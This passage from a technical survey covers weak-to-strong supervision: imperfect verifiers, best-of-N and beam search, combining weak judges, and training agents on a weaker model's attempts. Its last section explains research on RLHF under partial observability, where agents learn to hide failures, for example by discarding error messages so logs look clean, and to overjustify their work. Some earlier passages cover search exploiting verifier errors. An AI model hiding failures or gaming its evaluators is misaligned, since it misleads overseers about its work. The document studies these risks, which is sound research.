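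When the process model picked the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, its choice was correct on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. An outcome reward model, trained only on whether final answers were right, did worse at every number of solutions, and the gap widened as that number grew. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the process model reached 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

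### The ceiling set by an imperfect verifier

Suppose the strong model is right 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Best-of-N returns a random accepted answer, or a random rejected one if the verifier accepts none. Of all the model's answers, 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% are right and accepted, and 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% are wrong and accepted. The verifier therefore accepts 34% of answers, and 0.27/0.34, or 79%, of those are right.

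| N | Accuracy with this verifier | Questions with at least one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 47% | 51% |
| 4 | 65% | 76% |
| 8 | 77% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 99.7% |
| No limit | 79% | 100% |

More samples make it likelier that the verifier accepts something, but they don't make an accepted answer any likelier to be right. With p for the strong model's accuracy, t for the share of right answers accepted and f for the false-positive rate, the ceiling is

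p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Raising t from 90% to 100% would lift the ceiling only from 79% to 81%, while halving f would lift it to 89%. As with tilting, the ceiling falls quickly on harder questions, dropping to 8% on those the strong model gets right 1% of the time.

A verifier that gives a graded score has no fixed ceiling of this kind. As N grows, accuracy approaches the share of the very highest-scoring answers that are correct, which can be above or below 79%.

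The calculation assumes that every question is equally hard and that each wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of fooling the verifier. In practice, errors cluster by question. Suppose the verifier still has an average false-positive rate of 10%, but accepts every wrong answer on a tenth of the questions and none on the rest. With unlimited samples, accuracy approaches 100% on nine-tenths of the questions and stays at 28% on the others, for an average of 93%. Clustering raises the ceiling, but more sampling or checking can't remove the remaining errors. A second check of each answer would cut the false-positive rate to 1% and raise the original ceiling to 97% if the verifier's errors were independent, but it doesn't help when they depend on the question, because the verifier makes the same mistakes again.

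The ceiling falls further when the strong model's own errors cluster on certain questions. If its 30% average accuracy comes from being right 60% of the time on half the questions and never on the others, the original verifier's ceiling drops to 47%, and no verifier could do better than 50%.

An exact check can remove the ceiling even when it is impractical to run on every answer. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) uses a noisy, easily computed score only to decide which answers to check exactly, and stops when one passes. Checking only the answers that the verifier above accepts reduces the average number of exact checks per question from 3.3 to 1.3, but raises the average number of answers written from 3.3 to 3.7.

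The algorithm doesn't need to know these rates. It enlarges the pool of answers in stages and runs the exact check on the highest-scoring ones at each stage. On problems for which at least one sampled answer was right, it always found a right one. Its cost was 2.9 times lower on competition maths and 5.5 times lower on programming than that of the cheapest fixed plan that did the same. It relies on higher-scoring answers being at least as likely to pass the exact check as lower-scoring ones. In weak supervision, the exact check might be a slow human expert, and some tasks would have no exact check.

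### Combining many weak verifiers

Where no exact check exists, a developer can combine several imperfect ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that estimates each verifier's reliability from how often the verifiers agree. If three verifiers each accept 34% of answers and their verdicts are unrelated, any two will both accept the same answer 12% of the time. If all three are like the verifier above and make independent errors, any two will both accept it 25% of the time (0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1²). Weaver assumes that only correctness makes verdicts agree more often than chance, and it finds the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers that best reproduce all the pairwise agreements.

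The estimates then set the weight of each verdict. For the verifier above, each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 9, and each rejection divides them by 9. If all three verdicts are acceptances, the odds rise from 0.3/0.7 to about 312. Two acceptances and one rejection leave the answer 79% likely to be right, the same as a single acceptance.

In the main experiment, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 generated 100 answers to each question, and Weaver combined 33 reward models and judges, each with about 8 to 72 billion parameters. The averages below cover MATH, GPQA Diamond and two sets of general-knowledge questions.

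| How the system chose an answer | MATH | GPQA Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked single reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closed 82% of the gap in accuracy between taking the first answer and selecting answers with a perfect verifier. A plain average of the verifiers' scores did much worse, partly because the verifiers varied so much in quality. Accuracy differed by up to 37.5 points depending on which single verifier selected the answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and verifiers no larger than that, Weaver averaged 70.0% accuracy, against 57.2% for majority voting.

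"Weak" here means imperfect. Many of the verifiers were about as large as the model they judged, so the result is evidence about combining noisy judgements, not about less capable supervisors. Weaver also needs correct labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how often the strong model is right. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe a refinement that groups questions by the observed ratio of right to wrong answers, which requires an answer key.

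The GPQA column shows that the Llama model's errors cluster strongly on certain questions. If the model had a 42.9% chance on every question, 100 attempts would almost always include a right answer. But all 100 attempts failed on 19% of the questions, although each offers only four choices. The verifiers share errors too. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding verifiers helped less and less, which they attribute to biases the verifiers share on hard questions. Weaver would overestimate the reliability of verifiers with shared biases, because those biases make their verdicts agree.

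They also trained a 400-million-parameter verifier on Weaver's combined scores, and it kept about 98% of the accuracy. This is the paper's clearest case of a small verifier guiding a much larger model, though the small one learned its judgements from the large ensemble. The paper claims a 99.97% reduction in compute, but its figures of 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOPs per question give a reduction of 97%.

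### How small errors add up over many steps

Beam search uses its verifier at every step, so errors that have little effect at one step can accumulate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a toy task. A model writes a string of letters, choosing equally among A, B and C, and any string without a C is correct. A perfect step verifier would lead to As and Bs in equal numbers. If the verifier instead scores partial strings that end in A 10% too high, a sampler that weights each choice by its score picks A 52.4% of the time.

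Over 100 letters, that adds about two As to an expected 50, which is within the normal variation of about five. Over 10,000 letters, it adds 238 where the normal variation is about 50, so the output is easy to tell apart from a correctly drawn sample. The distortion grows with the size of the error times the square root of the length. Every string in the example is still correct, but any habit that a verifier slightly overrates could cause the same drift.

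In their other example, the verifier's scores are accurate but arrive one step late. All candidates for the next step then get the same score, so the search does no better than the unguided model. However, the late score shows whether the previous step was good, which is useful to a search that can go back.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the search erase steps. At each point, their algorithm, VGB, randomly adds a step or removes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the strong model and the verifier. They chose these probabilities so that, in the long run, VGB returns finished answers in the right proportions even if the scores for unfinished ones are wrong. In tests on balanced brackets and on writing test cases for Python programs, VGB matched the target distribution better than simpler sampling methods did. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in the scores of finished answers,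 so a weak supervisor's misjudgements of those would remain.

### Verifiers that reason before scoring

Reasoning can make a small process verifier more accurate. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models to examine each step of a solution in writing before judging it. For training data, they used 1,000 checks written by a 32-billion-parameter model, which contained about 8,000 verdicts on steps. They kept a check only if all its verdicts matched the human labels collected by Lightman and colleagues.

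The resulting verifiers, called ThinkPRM, outperformed classifiers that started from the same models and trained on 712,000 step labels. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first mistake in a solution, they scored up to 8 points higher on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed mistakes and false alarms. The 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM also gave better beam search results than either the classifier or the same 1.5B model prompted as a judge, when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the solutions to 100 MATH problems.

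Without fine-tuning, the reasoning models were poor judges. Many never reached a verdict, some tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, and changing a few words of the instructions could shift their F1 scores by 3 to 4 points. Khalifa and colleagues needed far fewer labels than earlier work, but those labels were reliable. Where human labels are missing, they suggest estimating step labels from repeated attempts at the problem, but this requires a way to check final answers.

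### Scoring progress with a weaker model

Earlier automated methods scored a step by the chance of reaching the right answer after it, which they estimated by having the strong model finish the solution many times and counting the successes. Setlur and colleagues add a term for progress, the change in that chance that the step itself made. Suppose one partial solution has a 60% chance and its next step lowers that to 55%, while another has a 30% chance and its next step raises it to 50%. A beam search that keeps only the solution with the higher chance keeps the first, even though its latest step was harmful. With equal weight on both terms, the first scores 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 and the second scores 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70.

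A separate model, the prover, measures this progress. A prover that is too weak fails from nearly every starting point, and one that is too strong succeeds from nearly every one, so neither registers much change. The experiments mostly used provers that make K attempts at a problem and succeed if any attempt is right. If the original model's chance of success is q, the prover's is 1 − (1 − q)^K.

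| Prover | Progress when a step raises q from 5% to 15% | Progress when a step raises q from 20% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10 points | 20 points |
| Best of 4 | 29 points | 28 points |
| Best of 32 | 19 points | 0.1 points |

The experiments tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the MATH benchmark. The 2B model's beam search performed better when guided by a best-of-4 prover than by a best-of-2 or best-of-32 prover. At all three model sizes, beam search guided by best-of-4 provers was 8 to 10% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model.

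When the Gemma models served as provers for one another, the 27B model's search worked better with the 9B model as prover than with itself. The smaller models did best with a larger prover, so a weaker prover is not better in general. In reinforcement learning with the same kind of score, the 2B prover worked best for both the 2B and the 9B policy.

The prover is weak only in ability, since an answer key determines which of its attempts succeeded and the process reward model learns from those results. If a weak judge graded the attempts instead, its errors would enter the progress scores, and a step that made a wrong answer more convincing to the judge would count as progress.

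### Weak-to-strong search

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) supervises a strong model with two small ones, one tuned to people's preferences and one not. It scores the strong model's text by the shift described earlier, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability for the text to the untuned model's.

The shift can also score an unfinished answer. If the tuned model is the best policy for some reward under a KL penalty, the shift for each token is

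β × [value after the token − value before it]

where the value is the expected final reward, less the penalty, if the tuned model writes the rest. When the search adds up the shifts for a partial answer, all the intermediate values cancel, which leaves β times the difference between the current value and the value at the start. The running total therefore estimates how well the answer is likely to turn out, without a separately trained process reward model. Real tuned models are not the best possible policy, so the estimate is approximate.

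The algorithm, chunk-level beam search, keeps W partial answers. The strong model generates K continuations of L tokens for each, the small models score the results, and the search keeps the best W. With W = 1 and no limit on L, it reduces to best-of-N. The small models process the strong model's output as ordinary text, so the method also works on models available only through an API.

In the hardest test, two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu, guided larger models on the 805 requests in AlpacaEval 2.0. The scores are win rates against GPT-4-turbo, corrected for answer length. GPT-4-turbo also judged the answers.

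| Strong model | Alone | Best-of-N, Zephyr pair | Search, Zephyr pair | Search, Tulu pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 13.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 19.8% |

The tuned Zephyr model scored 13.2% alone and the tuned Tulu model 9.5%, so in most rows the supervisor was clearly weaker than the model it improved. The untuned Tulu model scored 9.0%, only half a point below the tuned one, yet the pair raised Llama-3-70B's score by nearly five points. A small difference in quality between two weak models can evidently guide a strong model to a much larger improvement.

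The gains are modest, and with the Zephyr pair, best-of-N using the same score achieved about half or more of them. On summarisation, a GPT-2 pair of 124 million parameters guided models of up to 8 billion. Search beat best-of-N by a wider margin there and nearly matched fine-tuning the large models directly.

Zhou and colleagues left open whether the method would work on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as maths. The closest follow-up evidence is Feng and colleagues' Direct-OPD, which improved larger models at maths by training on the shift. Feng and colleagues warn that a high shift can be meaningless in text the small models would rarely write, and this also applies to search.

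### How much search exploits the verifier's errors

Best-of-N limits exploitation in a way that reinforcement learning does not. An answer can be chosen only if the strong model writes it in one of N attempts, so selection makes no answer more than N times likelier than it was. An error that always gets the top score, like the invented citations in the earlier example, reaches half of all answers at

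N ≈ 0.7 / starting share

which is 69 for a 1% share. Rarity therefore protects better here than in exponential tilting, since an error ten times rarer needs ten times as many samples. The unprompted patterns that Lyu and colleagues counted would need an N of about 6,400 even if the judge always ranked them first.

The drift from the starting policy grows correspondingly slowly. When no two scores tie, the KL divergence for best-of-N is

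ln N − (N − 1)/N

or 1.8 for N = 16, 6.5 for N = 1,860 and 10 for N = 60,000. In the best-of-N formula from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, with a = 1 and b = 0.2 chosen for illustration, true quality would peak at an N of about 1,400.

Choosing at every step removes much of this protection. A search that keeps one partial solution and picks the best of four continuations at each of ten steps can make a particular solution up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times more likely, while generating no more text than best-of-4. Zhou and colleagues warn that shorter chunks and more candidates steer the strong model more firmly but may lead to over-optimisation. Their results provide little evidence about that risk, because they used only 4 candidates at a time with the 70B models and 16 with most of the others.

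In experiments, search has mostly exploited verifiers' errors only mildly. Lightman and colleagues found that on the easiest fifth of their problems, the outcome reward model's accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples increased, because it gave some wrong solutions high scores. The process reward model's accuracy did not decline, perhaps partly because the team repeatedly had people label the wrong solutions that its current version scored highest. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests with up to 1,024 samples, most simpler methods levelled off after a few answers, as the ceiling calculation predicts when wrong answers score no higher than right ones.

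The fixed policy also limits what search can gain, since a verifier can't select a right answer that the strong model never writes. In one of Lightman and colleagues' hand-picked examples, the solver got a trigonometry problem right only 0.1% of the time. About two of its 1,860 solutions would have been right, and the process model still found a correct one. The verifier in the ceiling calculation would have accepted those two along with about 186 wrong ones.

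Repeating the procedure with training in between loosens both limits. If a developer fine-tunes the strong model on the selected answers and then searches again, each round starts from the answer probabilities that the previous round produced. Four rounds of best-of-16 could make both mistakes that the verifier scores highly and correct solutions that were initially rare up to 16⁴, or 65,536, times more likely.

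## Training agents on a weak model's action sequences

Researchers have also used fine-tuning on selected attempts to try weak-to-strong supervision on agents. An agent outputs a whole trajectory, and often the only feedback its environment gives is one score at the end.

### Why long tasks are harder to supervise

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, it completes a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. This compounding also changes how well a weakly supervised student appears to do, for example if the student gets 98.5% of steps right, halfway between the weak supervisor's 98% and the strong ceiling of 99%.

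| Steps in the task | Weak supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98.5% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 82% | 86% | 90% | 49% |
| 100 | 13% | 22% | 37% | 38% |
| 400 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |

The student has learned equally well in every row, but its PGR shrinks as the task gets longer. A good result on short tasks may therefore overstate how much of the performance gap weak supervision would recover on long ones.

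Real agents don't fail at a constant rate, because they can retry a failed command and one early misunderstanding can spoil everything after it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, finds no general, empirically validated theory of how performance declines over long tasks. Agents tend to lose coherence abruptly, so the table illustrates the problem but doesn't forecast success rates.

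The single final score also forces training to spread credit over all the steps. If a shopping agent opens the wrong product, goes back, and buys the right one, training on the whole trajectory also teaches the detour. *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure* warns that learning directly from trajectories with failed actions can reinforce those actions, so it gives no credit to actions that the environment's text feedback reports as failures.

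### Merging a weak agent's attempts into a tree

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026), Ye, Wang and colleagues assigned credit differently, by comparing attempts that start the same way and then diverge. They used three simulated environments. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a description. In ScienceWorld, it carries out school-level experiments, such as testing whether a material conducts electricity. In ALFWorld, it does household chores.

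They first fine-tuned the weak agent, Llama2-7b, on expert demonstrations. The agent then attempted each training task several times, with different sampling settings to vary the attempts, and the environment scored each finished attempt from 0 to 1.

The next step merges the attempts at each task into a tree, with the instruction at the root. Each node holds an observation, the agent's written reasoning and its action. Two attempts share nodes as long as they take exactly the same actions after similar observations, and split into separate branches at the first difference.

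For example, suppose the weak agent tries six times to buy a lamp, starting with the same search each time. In four attempts it then opens one product and scores 1, 0, 0 and 0. In the other two it opens a different product and scores 0.5 each time. The average score is 0.25 for the first product and 0.5 for the second. Because the search was the same in all six attempts, the difference is attributed to the choice of product.

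Ye and colleagues tried two ways of training the strong student on this tree. One of them, TreeDPO, builds preference pairs where paths diverge and uses DPO to train the student to prefer the continuation that led to better scores. A KL penalty in the loss keeps the student close to the weak agent.

The other method extracts one good path per task for the student to imitate. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that repeatedly walks down a tree and updates its estimate of each branch. At each node it picks the branch with the highest value of

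average reward + γ × √(ln(total visits) / visits to this branch)

The square-root term favours branches that the search has rarely visited, and γ sets how strongly. After many walks, the method starts at the root, follows the branch with the best average at each node, and fine-tunes the student on the resulting path.

In the lamp example, the method would choose the second product, even though the weak agent bought the first in its single best attempt. The method favours choices that usually worked over ones that worked once. Branches merge only when the actions match exactly, so every path in the tree is a sequence of actions that the weak agent took.

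### Results against expert demonstrations

The main student was Llama2-13b. Ye and colleagues compared it with the same model trained on expert demonstrations, and with versions that had further training or help. ETO, an earlier method, lets the expert-trained model explore the tasks, then uses DPO to train it to prefer its better attempts to its worse ones. The "ceiling model" is the expert-trained model after DPO training to prefer expert demonstrations to its own attempts. The table gives average reward, multiplied by 100.

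| Model | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent, expert demonstrations | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Student, TreeDPO | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Student, tree search | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Strong model, expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Strong model, ETO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| Strong model, best of 8 attempts | 52.3 | 55.3 | 55.2 |
| Ceiling model | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

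The paper reports average reward gains of 11.6% on WebShop and 11.7% on ALFWorld over the strong model trained on expert demonstrations. Its table supports both figures, but they are relative gains. The student's absolute gains were 5.9 points on WebShop, 6.0 on ALFWorld and 4.6 on ScienceWorld. ALFWorld scores each of its 134 test tasks as a success or a failure, so the student solved 77 and the expert-trained model 69. That difference of eight tasks is not much larger than the chance variation between two such scores.

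PGR relative to the ceiling model was 88% on WebShop, 108% on ScienceWorld and 89% on ALFWorld. Relative to the expert-trained model, which is closer to the strong ceiling of the 2023 experiments, it was between 137% and 251%. Two figures in the paper's discussion don't match its results table. The discussion gives TreeDPO's largest gain over the weak agent as 4.3%, and the share of the ceiling model's performance recovered as up to 39.4%, but in the table TreeDPO gained 6 to 14 points and recovered more than half of the gap in every environment.

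The ScienceWorld result depends on the number of attempts in each tree. The student beat the ceiling model with five attempts per task (scoring 57.6) and with six (58.2), but not with seven (54.9). Ye and colleagues found a similar decline in the other environments when the trees grew too large.

The gains also appeared with more capable students. Llama3-8b, supervised by Llama2-13b, scored 4.5 to 8.4 points higher with tree search than with expert demonstrations, and Llama2-70b scored 4.5 to 5.3 points higher.

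### What the environment contributed

The environment scored the weak agent's attempts, so there was no doubt about which ones succeeded, as in training with an answer key.

When a weak agent's attempts can be scored reliably, a student can train on the best ones, which are much better than the agent's average. On ALFWorld the weak agent succeeds about 45% of the time. If its attempts were independent, six attempts at a task would include at least one success about 97% of the time. Its failures probably cluster on certain tasks, so the true figure is lower, but the selected attempts still succeed far more often than the weak agent does on average.

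The student can beat the "ceiling" because the ceiling is the score the strong model reaches with one kind of correct supervision, not a limit on what it can do. Expert demonstrations show one good way of doing each task and give no information about other actions. The environment's scores add correct information about those other actions, including which plausible choices fail. The ceiling model gets little of this information because its training always ranks the expert's attempt above its own.

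ETO did use the environment's scores, and the tree-search student still beat it by 3.3 to 4.9 points. That advantage might come from the tree or from the weak agent's attempts, since ETO uses neither.

Ye and colleagues also prove a guarantee for TreeDPO, and it too depends on correct scores. They assume that the strong model could learn a policy that beats the expert-trained one and agrees with every preference pair. If a judge mislabelled some pairs, a good policy would disagree with them. The KL penalty also makes the guarantee weaker the further the best policy is from the weak agent. On ScienceWorld, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the score from 54.9 to 49.2, below that of the model trained on expert demonstrations.

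### Other small models that guide stronger agents

Few published experiments have a weaker model supervise a stronger agent, and the closest ones use the weak model to steer the agent without training it. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used the same three environments and six others. An 8-billion-parameter Llama agent explored each training task, and the environment scored complete attempts. A reward model of the same size then learned to predict, for each intermediate state, the average score of the attempts that passed through it.

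The reward model then chose among five attempts by an agent that had not been fine-tuned. This raised the 8B agent's average score from 52.7 to 61.5 and a 70B Llama agent's by 12.6 points. Fine-tuning an agent on one environment usually made it worse on the others, whereas a reward model fine-tuned on one environment mostly helped on the others. Xia and colleagues suggest that training on actions overfits to familiar sequences and suppresses valid but unfamiliar ones. If so, a weak supervisor's scores may transfer better than its trajectories.

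Their results also cast doubt on one of Ye and colleagues' baselines. Choosing the best of eight attempts by the environment's own score raised the expert-trained Llama2-13b by only 3.7 points on ALFWorld. In Xia and colleagues' version of ALFWorld, choosing the best of five attempts by an imperfect learned score raised a fine-tuned 8B agent from 71.6 to 94.8. The gain in Ye and colleagues' baseline may have been small because the eight attempts were nearly identical.

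In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to advise larger coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Every 5 or 10 steps, the critic read the trajectory so far, looked for errors such as repeating a failed command, and suggested a direction. It was not allowed to write code or commands. The trained critics raised the share of resolved issues by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points across six agents, none of which were retrained.

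The critics got much of their skill from a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the critiques they trained on and then chose the better and worse critiques for a round of DPO. Without that training, a 4B critic raised the 32B Qwen3 agent's success rate only from 8.8% to 10.2%, although the agent submitted a solution far more often. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, the rate was 26.8%.

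In *Weak-for-Strong* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs that called a stronger model, for instance to solve a problem several ways and compare the answers. The small model revised each program after seeing its accuracy on labelled questions, and reinforcement learning rewarded revisions that improved the accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini as the stronger model, the final programs scored 45.9% on GPQA, compared with 42.0% for the best competing method, which used the larger GPT-4o to design its programs.

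| Study | What the weak model provided | What supplied the reliable judgement | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Attempts for the student to learn from | Environment scores | Simulated shopping, science and chores |
| Xia and colleagues | Scores for choosing among attempts | Environment scores during training | Similar simulations, text games and tool use |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Advice during the task | A stronger model's critiques during training | Software issues, up to 150 steps |
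| Nie and colleagues | Programs that call the strong model | Accuracy on labelled questions | Single questions and short programs |

Researchers usually train coding and computer-use agents on the same kinds of reliable signal. In *SWE-Next* (2026), a student model learns from the trajectories of an expert system that solves software tasks in at most 40 steps. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) trains a computer-use agent with programs that check the outcome of each task.

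*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) comes closer to weak supervision. It studies whether automated agent design can work with complementary labels, which only rule out a wrong answer, instead of labels that give the correct one. It assumes that no single human expert could check all of a superhuman system's work.

These tasks are short compared with the hours-long ones that frontier agents now attempt. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish 67% of 40-step tasks and 22% of 150-step tasks, but only about one in 23,000 tasks of 1,000 steps. Imitating short stretches of work may not be enough either. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), tripling the length of trajectory covered in training raised the number of successful attempts from 78 to 111, and extending it by another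 third brought no further gain. The experiment did not involve a weak supervisor, but it suggests that an agent would miss much of the benefit of training if its supervisor could only demonstrate or check short stretches.

### An experiment with a weak judge of success

Ye and colleagues' setup could test a weak judge with one change. A weak model would decide whether each attempt succeeded, and the researchers would hide the environment's scores until the final evaluation. They would train three copies of the strong student on the same attempts, one with the environment's scores, one with the judge's verdicts, and one on every attempt without selection. Comparing their true success rates would show how much of the student's gain remains when the judge is also weak.

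The judge's errors would do the most harm on the tasks where the student most needs help. Suppose the judge errs as often as the verifier in the best-of-N example, accepting 90% of successes and 10% of failures. On tasks where the weak agent succeeds 45% of the time, 88% of accepted attempts would be real successes, but on tasks where it succeeds 5% of the time, only 32% would be. On tasks the weak agent always fails, the judge would still accept at least one of six attempts 47% of the time, and the student would learn from a failure.

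This version would mainly test imitation, because the weak agent's attempts are fixed before the student trains. To test exploitation of the judge, researchers would have to let the student make its own attempts, train on those the judge accepts, and repeat. They would then track whether the judge's false-positive rate rises, as it did for Wang's judges on maths.

Xia and colleagues' results suggest that an untrained weak judge would do badly. When they prompted an 8B language model to pick the best of five attempts, the average score across the nine environments was 0.6 points lower than with no selection. With their agent fine-tuned on expert demonstrations, the same kind of judge lowered the score in all three training environments, with the largest drop, 6.7 points, on ALFWorld.

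A trained judge might do better. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), a language model reads a coding agent's trajectory, writes out its reasoning, and decides whether the agent resolved the issue. It first learns from a more capable model's comparisons of successful and failed attempts, then by reinforcement learning with unit-test results as the correct answers. To make such a judge a weak supervisor in the 2023 sense, researchers could train a small one on issues with tests, then use its verdicts to train a stronger agent on issues whose tests they withhold. They could then run the withheld tests to check whether the agent had learned to fix software or only to produce trajectories that the judge accepts.

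## Supervisors who see only part of what an agent does

Unlike the judge in *SWE-Critix*, most people who use an agent don't read its whole trajectory. Under this partial observability, a supervisor can judge everything they see correctly and still be misled.

### Rewarding what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, modelled this situation for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward model learns from people's comparisons. In their model the agent knows the full state of its environment. The evaluator, who is the supervisor here, sees only observations, such as a log file. From these the evaluator forms a belief, which is a probability for each trajectory that might have produced them. The value of an observation to the evaluator is then

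believed value = sum over trajectories of (belief in the trajectory × its true value)

and the evaluator prefers observation 1 to observation 2 with probability

σ(c × [believed value of 1 − believed value of 2])

where c sets how reliably the evaluator picks the one that seems better. This is the Bradley-Terry model with believed values in place of true ones. Given unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns the believed values, and the policy learns to do work that looks good. Lang and colleagues argue that the same holds for DPO, because of its implicit reward model. They consider the model optimistic, since real people are less consistent than this evaluator.

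Suppose policy A completes 60% of its tasks and reports its failures, while policy B completes 50% and leaves no visible sign of failure. An evaluator who scores each policy by the share of its tasks that look complete gives A 0.6 and B 1.0, so training favours the worse policy.

A more sceptical evaluator does not solve the problem. Let p be the probability the evaluator assigns to a task being complete when its report is clean, meaning that it mentions no failure. B's reports are all clean, so it scores p. Only 60% of A's are clean, so it scores 0.6 × p, which is lower for any p above zero. A third policy, C, reports its failures and proves each success beyond doubt, but completes only 55% of its tasks because the proofs take effort.

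| Policy | Tasks completed | Score if p = 1 | Score if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reports failures | 60% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B, hides failures | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C, reports failures and proves successes | 55% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

An agent trained by the trusting evaluator learns to hide failures, while one trained by the sceptical evaluator learns to spend effort on proof. Policy A is the best, but it never gets the top score.

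An evaluator who knows each policy's record would rank the policies correctly. Clean reports from A would then be worth 1 and those from B 0.5, giving A a score of 0.6 and B a score of 0.5. Lang and colleagues make the same point in general, but call the assumption of such knowledge unrealistic. An evaluator who knew the policy that well could estimate its value without seeing any of its work.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

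Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is actually best. The overestimation error is the average amount by which the evaluator overrates a policy's trajectories, counting underrated ones as zero. The underestimation error is the average amount by which the evaluator underrates them, counting overrated ones as zero.

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference and looks better to the evaluator.
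- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference but is truly worse.

With a trusting evaluator, B commits deceptive inflation relative to A, because the evaluator overrates B by 0.5 on average and does not overrate A. With the sceptical evaluator, C overjustifies. The evaluator underrates A by 0.3 on average and does not underrate C, but C completes fewer tasks than A. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

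Their theorem concerns the policy that RLHF considers best. It assumes that the same trajectory always produces the same observations. If that policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not the one RLHF would choose, then RLHF's choice must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is an identity:

apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

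The policy that RLHF selects has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value. Overestimation and underestimation errors account for the gap between apparent and true value, so the selected policy must have either a higher overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification.

The definitions do not require intent to deceive. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics software and can add a command that discards error messages. If the log has no record of the software, the evaluator cannot tell whether the installation failed or the agent never tried it. An evaluator who thinks the agent is unlikely to hide errors will end up rewarding it for hiding them. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log, which the evaluator dislikes reading.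 If the evaluator doubts that an installation succeeded when there is no message, the agent learns to produce the long log anyway. In small simulations, the point at which the agent began to hide errors matched the theory exactly.

### When the true reward cannot be recovered

A learning algorithm might correct for partial observability if it were given the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues asked how much such an algorithm could learn from unlimited comparisons and an exact description of those beliefs.

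Suppose an installation succeeds with a clean log, and the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent left error messages on or switched them off. If the evaluator values the first at 5 and the second at 1, they rate the clean log at 3. An evaluator with values of 1 and 5 would also rate it at 3, and so would one with values of −94 and 100. As long as no log ever shows whether the messages were on, all three evaluators would make the same choices in every comparison, so the algorithm cannot determine from those choices whether an evaluator likes or dislikes hidden errors.

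In general, two sets of values produce the same feedback if, apart from a constant added to every value, their difference averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of such differences the ambiguity. They count only differences that could come from adding up rewards for the states an agent passes through, and this restriction sometimes removes the ambiguity. In the example with the long log, it does, and the feedback determines the true values. In the example with hidden errors, the ambiguity remains, and training on some of the values that fit the feedback would teach the agent to hide errors.

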